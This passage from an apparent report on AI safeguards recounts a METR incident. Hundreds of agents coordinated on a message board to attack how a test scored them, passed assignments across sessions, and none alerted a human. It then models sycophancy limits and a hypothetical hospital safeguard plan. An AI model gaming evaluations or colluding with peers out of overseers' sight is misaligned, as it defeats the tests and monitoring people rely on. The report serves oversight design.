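| 8 | Agents are exchanging messages again, and one starts the main message board |
| 9 | Six hours after the board's first message, 76 agents have posted 1,953 messages |
| 11 | The share of agents on the board taking part in the attack rises from about 20% to over 90% |
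| 13 | About 1,200 agents have used the board, sending over 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 have joined the attack |

New agents rediscovered the behaviour within a day of the restart, even though the old messages had been erased. The board also let work outlast individual agents. The agent that started it passed its notes to a newer agent with the same task, which then gave out hundreds of assignments. METR sampled 30 agents at random and found that nine had received work traceable to this coordinator.

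The reason so many joined is less clear. The messages may have persuaded the agents, but nearly all the agents were copies of one research model, and many faced similar tasks that were impossible to complete as instructed, so they might have responded the same way to the same opportunity without any social influence. One researcher also noted that the agents' training had included some collaboration. METR's data cover only agents that used the board, so there is no comparison group of agents that never saw it.

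An AI model read the written reasoning of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour and classified their reasons for joining, allowing several per agent. It found that 97 wanted information about how the test scored them, while 21 wanted to help their peers. This suggests that the messages mainly spread information and assignments, not a new goal. METR did not check these classifications closely, and warns that it had to delegate much of the analysis to unreliable AI agents. The investigation did not cover the causes in training.

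Restraint also spread through messages. One agent asked the others whether it should email a dataset's owner to request access. Another objected on ethical grounds, and the first dropped the idea. But METR found only a handful of agents that considered alerting a human, and none that alerted one. An operator should therefore have people or separate software read the messages rather than rely on the agents to report one another.

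Tests of single agents would miss any effect of messages between agents. To estimate that effect, a developer could give the same tasks to agents working alone and to groups with a shared channel, then compare how often agents break rules in each setting.

### How safeguards can interfere with one another

Freezing one assistant can make the average worse if its rivals keep improving. Suppose A's developer freezes it at 10% flattery while B rises to 32%. If A still ends the year with 30% of use, the average rises by 5.4 points, compared with 6.6 without the freeze. But if A ends with only 20%, the average rises by 7.6 points. In this example, the freeze makes the average worse if it reduces A's final share by more than about 5.5 points. A safeguard that applies to every competitor avoids this problem.

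The closest evidence that safeguards push users to rivals comes from model withdrawals. PC Gamer's *People with AI partners are looking for a new home* (2026) reports that before OpenAI retired GPT-4o, users advised one another on moving to other models, most often Claude. The article doesn't show how many users moved, or whether a freeze would have the same effect.

Restrictions can also push people out of the regulated market. According to *When AI Companions Disappear*, some users tried to rebuild lost companions on their own computers or through APIs, while others cancelled subscriptions or left their platforms. Not everyone can rebuild a companion, because it takes equipment and technical skill. When it was suggested to one person, they replied, "I do not have a computer". Still, if licensed assistants flatter in 10% of answers and 15% of use moves to unlicensed ones that flatter in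 30%, the overall average is 13%, but a regulator that measures only licensed assistants will still record 10%.

Update review can work against diversity because much of its cost is fixed. If a year of reviews costs $1 million, a company with 100 million users pays one cent per user, while a company with 1 million users pays a dollar. Small developers may then leave the market or build on a large company's model. This argument rests on arithmetic rather than data about AI companies. A regulator could reduce the problem by providing shared tests or requiring less testing of products with few users.

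Developers may also be able to choose which rule applies by changing a product's name. Suppose an update would raise A's flattery from 10% to 14%. A review that allows a total rise of 2 points would block it, but the same weights could pass as a new product if the licence allows anything up to 20%. Conversely, if updates don't need a licence, a developer could avoid the licensing test by releasing a new model as an update. Applying both limits whenever one system takes over another's users would prevent this, whatever the developer calls the new system.

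Rules that make it easier to switch between AI providers can weaken limits on an assistant's memory, because users can bring stored text with them. Tom's Guide's *I quit ChatGPT* (2026) reports that Google was testing a tool that lets Gemini users import their ChatGPT history. A provider that offers such imports should test its assistant with imported histories.

### A complete set for a hospital network

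A hypothetical hospital network's AI assistants handle a million patient conversations each year. The network wants to limit how often they agree with a patient's false belief about treatment. System X handles 60% of conversations and agrees with a false belief in 4% of them. System Y handles 40% and does so in 6%, so the average is 4.8%. The network will accept a rise of up to 2 percentage points in a year, and proposes the following set of safeguards.

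| Safeguard | What the network does |
|---|---|
| Deployment licensing | Approves only systems that agree with a false belief in less than 8% of test conversations |
| Diversity requirements | Uses two separately pretrained models and gives neither more than 60% of conversations |
| Market rules | Ignores patient ratings when dividing work, and requires six months' notice before a model is retired |
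| Weight freezing | Buys pinned snapshots through the API |
| Update review | Compares every changed version with the original on 8,000 questions |
| Memory limits | Clears each conversation when it ends, and stops agents from editing their own instructions |
| Withdrawal | Can switch off either system within an hour |

If neither system changes, the cap keeps Y's share at or below 60%, so the average can't exceed 5.2%, a rise of 0.4 points. The contracts manager can use monthly usage figures to see changes in share.

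The review limits changes in the systems themselves. With one answer per question from each version, a test needs about 8,000 questions to detect a rise from 5% to 6% about four times in five. If each system became 1 percentage point worse without failing the review, and Y also reached its cap, the average would rise by 1.4 points to 6.2%, which is within the network's limit. The review team should repeat the test every three months, since the software around a pinned snapshot can still change.

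The safeguards leave a gap under competition. The developers may train future models to please their other customers, and the network will have to replace its snapshots when they are retired. The proposed rules treat a replacement as a new system, which only needs to stay below 8%. If both replacements came close to that limit, the average would rise by almost 3.2 points. The network should also compare each replacement with the original system. If no replacement passes, the network can reduce its use of AI for this work.

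Buying access through an app would make these replacements harder to manage. OpenAI kept GPT-5 models in ChatGPT for Enterprise customers until February 19, 2026, six days after most users lost them. It then retired GPT-5.1 on March 11 and removed GPT-4o from business customers' custom GPTs on April 3. A hospital using all of these would have had three deadlines in about six weeks.

Withdrawal conflicts with the cap. If the network switched off X, either Y would have to take all the conversations or staff would have to answer about 1,100 a day. Moving everything to Y would raise the average by 1.2 points and expose every patient to any new fault in Y. The network should decide in advance how many conversations staff can handle and how long Y may exceed its cap.

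Spread through text is harder to limit, because one assistant may write a summary in the medical record that another reads months later, and the hospital can't simply delete it. The network should label text written by AI, test its assistants with realistic records loaded, and add a warning about instructions that include a request to pass them on. The remaining risk depends on how many records contain a harmful text. If one appeared in 5% of conversations and raised their error rate by 10 percentage points, the average error rate would rise by 0.5 points. Someone who regularly searches the records for repeated AI-written passages would have the best chance of noticing such a text.

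None of these measures controls the chatbots that patients use at home. Suppose patients take one question in five to a consumer assistant that agrees with their false beliefs 25% of the time. The average rate of agreement across all their questions is then about 8.8%, and more than half of the harmful answers come from outside the network. The hospital couldn't see this in its own data, so it would have to survey patients and ask staff whether they use unapproved tools.

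The network also needs faster warning than a quarterly test can give. If X suddenly became 8 points worse, about 12,000 extra patients would receive a harmful answer in three months. Staff who graded 200 of X's conversations each week would have about an 80% chance of detecting the change within the first week, after about 900 extra harmful answers. The network can check whether the graders find errors by mixing conversations with known errors into the weekly sample.
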